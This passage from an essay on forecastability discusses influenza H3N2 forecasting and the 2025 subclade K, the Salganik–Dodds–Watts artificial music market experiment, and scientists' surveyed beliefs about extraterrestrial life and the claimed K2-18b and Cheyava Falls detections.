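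A crude forecast can be good enough for some purposes. According to *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution* (2020), a forecast that assumes no change over a year predicts the clades' shares of the virus population poorly, but often picks a strain that represents the next season's viruses well.

Much better scores usually come from an easier test. Nkonu, Annan and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring and Predicting Clade-Level Relative Transmission Fitness in Seasonal Influenza A*, trained a neural network to predict a virus's growth advantage from its genome, and it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in growth advantage among H3N2 viruses. But they tested it on a random fifth of their genomes, and had assigned every genome the growth advantage of its clade on its continent. The network could therefore score well by recognising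 clades it had already seen, without being able to predict the growth advantage of a new one.

### The virus that the vaccine missed

Experts choose influenza vaccine strains months before the season begins, and a new variant can spread in the meantime, as one did in 2025. In February the World Health Organization's experts chose an H3N2 strain for the 2025–26 season from a group called J.2. In August the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified a descendant of that group, subclade K, with ten further mutations in the haemagglutinin gene, according to CDC's *Circulation of Drifted Influenza A(H3N2) Viruses Compared and Clinical Implications* (2025). Kirsebom, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025*, found subclade K in none of the 91 H3N2 viruses sequenced in England between early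 March and mid-May, in 2 of 11 over the summer, and in 156 of 179 between late August and October.

Nobody could have forecast influenza subclade K in February 2025, but by September forecasters could predict its spread. *Seasonal influenza circulation patterns and projections for September 2025 to September 2026* (Huddleston, Chang and colleagues, 2025) predicted on 23 September that K would keep expanding over the coming year. The model did not show it becoming dominant in Africa or South America, but the report attributed this to a shortage of samples and predicted that K would spread there too. Five months later, *Seasonal influenza circulation patterns and projections for February 2026 to February 2027* (Huddleston, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reported that K was dominant worldwide.

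This was a real forecast and it was right, but it was not a hard one. Nkonu and colleagues estimate that in North America between July and September 2025 the ratio of K to the vaccine's lineage was rising by a factor of 10^0.021 a day, or about 40 per cent a week. Anyone who assumed that this would continue would have made the same prediction. In February 2026, however, Huddleston and colleagues saw no obvious successor to K. Several new groups were emerging within it, and different ones were growing fastest in Oceania, West Asia and Japan.

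Although the experts had not anticipated K, the vaccine worked about as well as usual. Kirsebom and colleagues estimated that it prevented 72 to 75 per cent of emergency visits and hospital admissions for influenza among children and adolescents, and 32 to 39 per cent among adults. Forecasters could have been right about the vaccine's protection while being wrong about the strain.

### Why a year is workable and a decade is not

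The formula for a clade's future share includes only clades that already exist. Over a few months this hardly matters, because the viruses that will be common are nearly always descendants of ones that researchers have already sequenced. Over a longer period, which clades become common depends increasingly on mutations that have not happened yet.

New types of H3N2 that escape much of the existing immunity appear every 3.3 years on average, according to *Reduced neutralising antibody responses against emerging 2025/26 influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 subclade D.3.1*. If they appeared at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−1/3.3), or about 74 per cent, over one year and about 5 per cent over ten. A ten-year forecast would usually have to identify about three successful new types in a row, and 30 to 40 amino acid changes. A forecaster with an even chance of picking each type would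 get all three right one time in eight. In practice the later picks would be harder than the first, because of epistasis and because people's immunity depends on which strains have already infected them.

It is much safer to forecast that in ten years H3N2 will still be changing the parts of haemagglutinin that antibodies attack. But broad forecasts can fail too. Until recently most influenza vaccines covered four lineages, and one of them, B/Yamagata, disappeared in 2020.

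A forecast that intelligence would evolve again is broad in this sense, so the failure of ten-year predictions about strains does not count heavily against it. But unlike forecasts of influenza or the weather, the forecast about intelligence has no track record.

### Eight markets for the same songs

Researchers have also run parallel histories with people. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), describes an experiment in which 14,341 visitors to a website, most of them teenagers and young adults, chose among 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it for free.

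The website assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. In the independent group, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight groups, which the researchers called worlds, people also saw how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. The eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of people, and all the counts started at zero. Biologists call this design a parallel replay.

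The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. The first time, every visitor saw the songs in a random order on a grid. The second time, visitors in the worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices much more noticeable.

The researchers measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to these people, by its share of downloads in the independent group, where they could not see one another's choices. They measured its success in each world by its share of downloads there. To measure unpredictability, they averaged the differences in a song's share between every pair of worlds. If a song had 2, 5 and 8 per cent of downloads in three worlds, for example, the differences would be 3, 3 and 6 points, and the average would be 4.

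Some variation would occur even without social influence, because 700 people is a fairly small sample. To allow for this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) a thousand times split the independent group into random halves of about 700 people and measured how much the halves differed (*Supporting Online Material for Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability*). In both experiments the worlds differed from one another significantly more than the halves did, and the gap was wider in the second.

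Quality predicted success only loosely. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Duncan Watts, one of the three researchers, later wrote in The New York Times that a song among the top five for quality had only about a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five of a given world. A song picked at random would have a 10 per cent chance. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th for quality, but it came first in one world and 40th in another.

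The experiment shows that both kinds of contingency that Beatty distinguished in evolution also occur in a human market. Identical starting points led to different results, and early downloads, which depended partly on luck, changed what later visitors chose. But in both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Someone who knew how the market worked could therefore have forecast that some songs would become big hits, but not which ones.

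Salganik and colleagues suggest that this is why experts are so bad at picking hits. It also explains why hits look inevitable afterwards. A critic in the world where "Lockdown" came first would easily have found merits in it, and could have discovered that its success wasn't inevitable only by looking at the other worlds or the independent group. Palaeontologists have the same difficulty with the Burgess animals, because they can't measure how well built an animal was independently of whether its descendants survived.

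The analogy with evolution is limited, however, because all 48 songs were available from the start and nobody could add a new one, whereas evolution's options depend on what has already evolved. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where there is advertising and people talk to their friends. The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, because 36 per cent of participants were female in the first and 74 per cent in the second, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

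### What scientists believe about life elsewhere

When nobody can rerun events or score forecasts, people often turn to expert opinion. Between February and June 2024, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues surveyed scientists for *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*. They asked how far respondents agreed that at least basic life is likely to exist elsewhere in the universe. They asked only astrobiologists about two further statements, one on organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria and one on organisms with cognitive abilities at least comparable to ours. All answers were on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

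| Likely to exist somewhere | Who answered | Response rate | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic life | 521 astrobiologists | about 44% | 86.6% |
| Basic life | 534 other scientists | about 38% | 88.4% |
| Complex life | Astrobiologists | about 37% | 67.4% |
| Intelligent life | Astrobiologists | about 38% | 58.2% |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the astrobiologists disagreed with the statement about basic life. For intelligent life, 10.2 per cent disagreed and nearly a third chose "neutral". Agreement fell by 19 percentage points between basic and complex life but by 9 between complex and intelligent life, so these scientists seem to regard the step to complex life as the bigger obstacle.

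In a survey on whether life exists anywhere beyond Earth, Vickers and colleagues found no significant difference between physicists and biologists. Many people expect physicists to be more optimistic, because physicists think about the size of the universe and biologists about the accidents of evolution. The best-known exchanges fit that pattern, since Simpson and Mayr were biologists and Sagan was an astronomer, but these few famous individuals were evidently a poor guide to their professions. Physicists and biologists could still differ on other questions, such as the chance of life on any one planet.

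### Why the agreement is weak evidence

Vickers himself points out that even someone very pessimistic about how often life starts should agree that life elsewhere is likely. If the universe has 10²⁰ habitable worlds and the chance of life starting on each is only one in 10¹⁸, the expected number of worlds with life is 100. The universe has more than 100 billion galaxies, so each would have about a billion habitable worlds on average. The same pessimist would give our own galaxy about one chance in a billion of having life that started independently of ours.

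The same applies to intelligence. A scientist who agrees with the statement need only think that the chance per planet is not much lower than one in the total number of suitable planets. Our own existence is already evidence against chances much lower than that, so the 58.2 per cent figure adds very little evidence. A scientist could agree and still think that a rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly not produce intelligence.

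The 521 answers are not independent evidence, because all the respondents know about the same single example of life. Lake sticklebacks are not all independent cases either, since many inherited their low-plated genes from one stock. Unlike influenza forecasters, the respondents have never been able to check their judgement on this subject against a result.

Vickers and colleagues use a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which confidence in a claim depends on both the agreement among experts and the strength of the evidence. They conclude that the survey justifies moderate rather than high confidence that basic life exists elsewhere. When a reviewer objected that the evidence was effectively zero, they cited an informal panel of four people at the UK Centre for Astrobiology, who rated the evidence at 7 out of 10 after about 20 minutes of discussion. The panel counted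 indirect evidence, such as the number of habitable environments, which shows how many places life could have begun but not how often it did.

The headline figure also depends on how one treats the neutral answers. Vickers suggests reporting a second figure that leaves them out, which raises agreement on basic life to 97.8 per cent. He thinks some scientists choose "neutral" because it cannot turn out to be wrong. But someone who has no idea would choose it too, and on this question that is a reasonable position.

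### Two claimed detections

Astrobiologists answer quite differently when there is specific evidence to judge. In April 2025 a team using the James Webb Space Telescope reported possible signs of dimethyl sulfide on the distant planet K2-18b. On Earth, this gas comes mostly from living things. In September NASA announced that a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls had features that ancient microbes might have left. For *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues emailed 1,270 astrobiologists soon after each announcement and asked whether scientists had probably found life.

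Of the 496 who replied about K2-18b, 6.6 per cent agreed and 65.3 per cent disagreed. Of the 424 who replied about the rock, 15.1 per cent agreed and 44.6 per cent disagreed. Although nearly everyone in the field thinks that life exists elsewhere, few respondents accepted either claim, and they were more doubtful about K2-18b than about the rock. Answers that vary with the evidence are more informative than agreement on a statement that even a strong pessimist could accept.

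Vickers and colleagues also converted the answers into average probabilities, counting "strongly disagree" as 5 per cent, "neutral" as 50 per cent and "strongly agree" as 95 per cent. This gives 28 per cent for K2-18b and 41 per cent for the rock. These figures seem too high, because the method treats people who decline to speculate as if they thought the claim as likely as not. Without the neutral answers, the averages fall to about 20 and 35 per cent. The rock has the higher average either way, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.

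The researchers plan to repeat both surveys in 2028, when new work on the planet or the rock may have strengthened or weakened each claim. They also plan to repeat the 2024 surveys every five years, but those answers will be much harder to score. Although a single discovery could prove the optimists right about life somewhere in the universe, no search could cover enough of it to prove them wrong.
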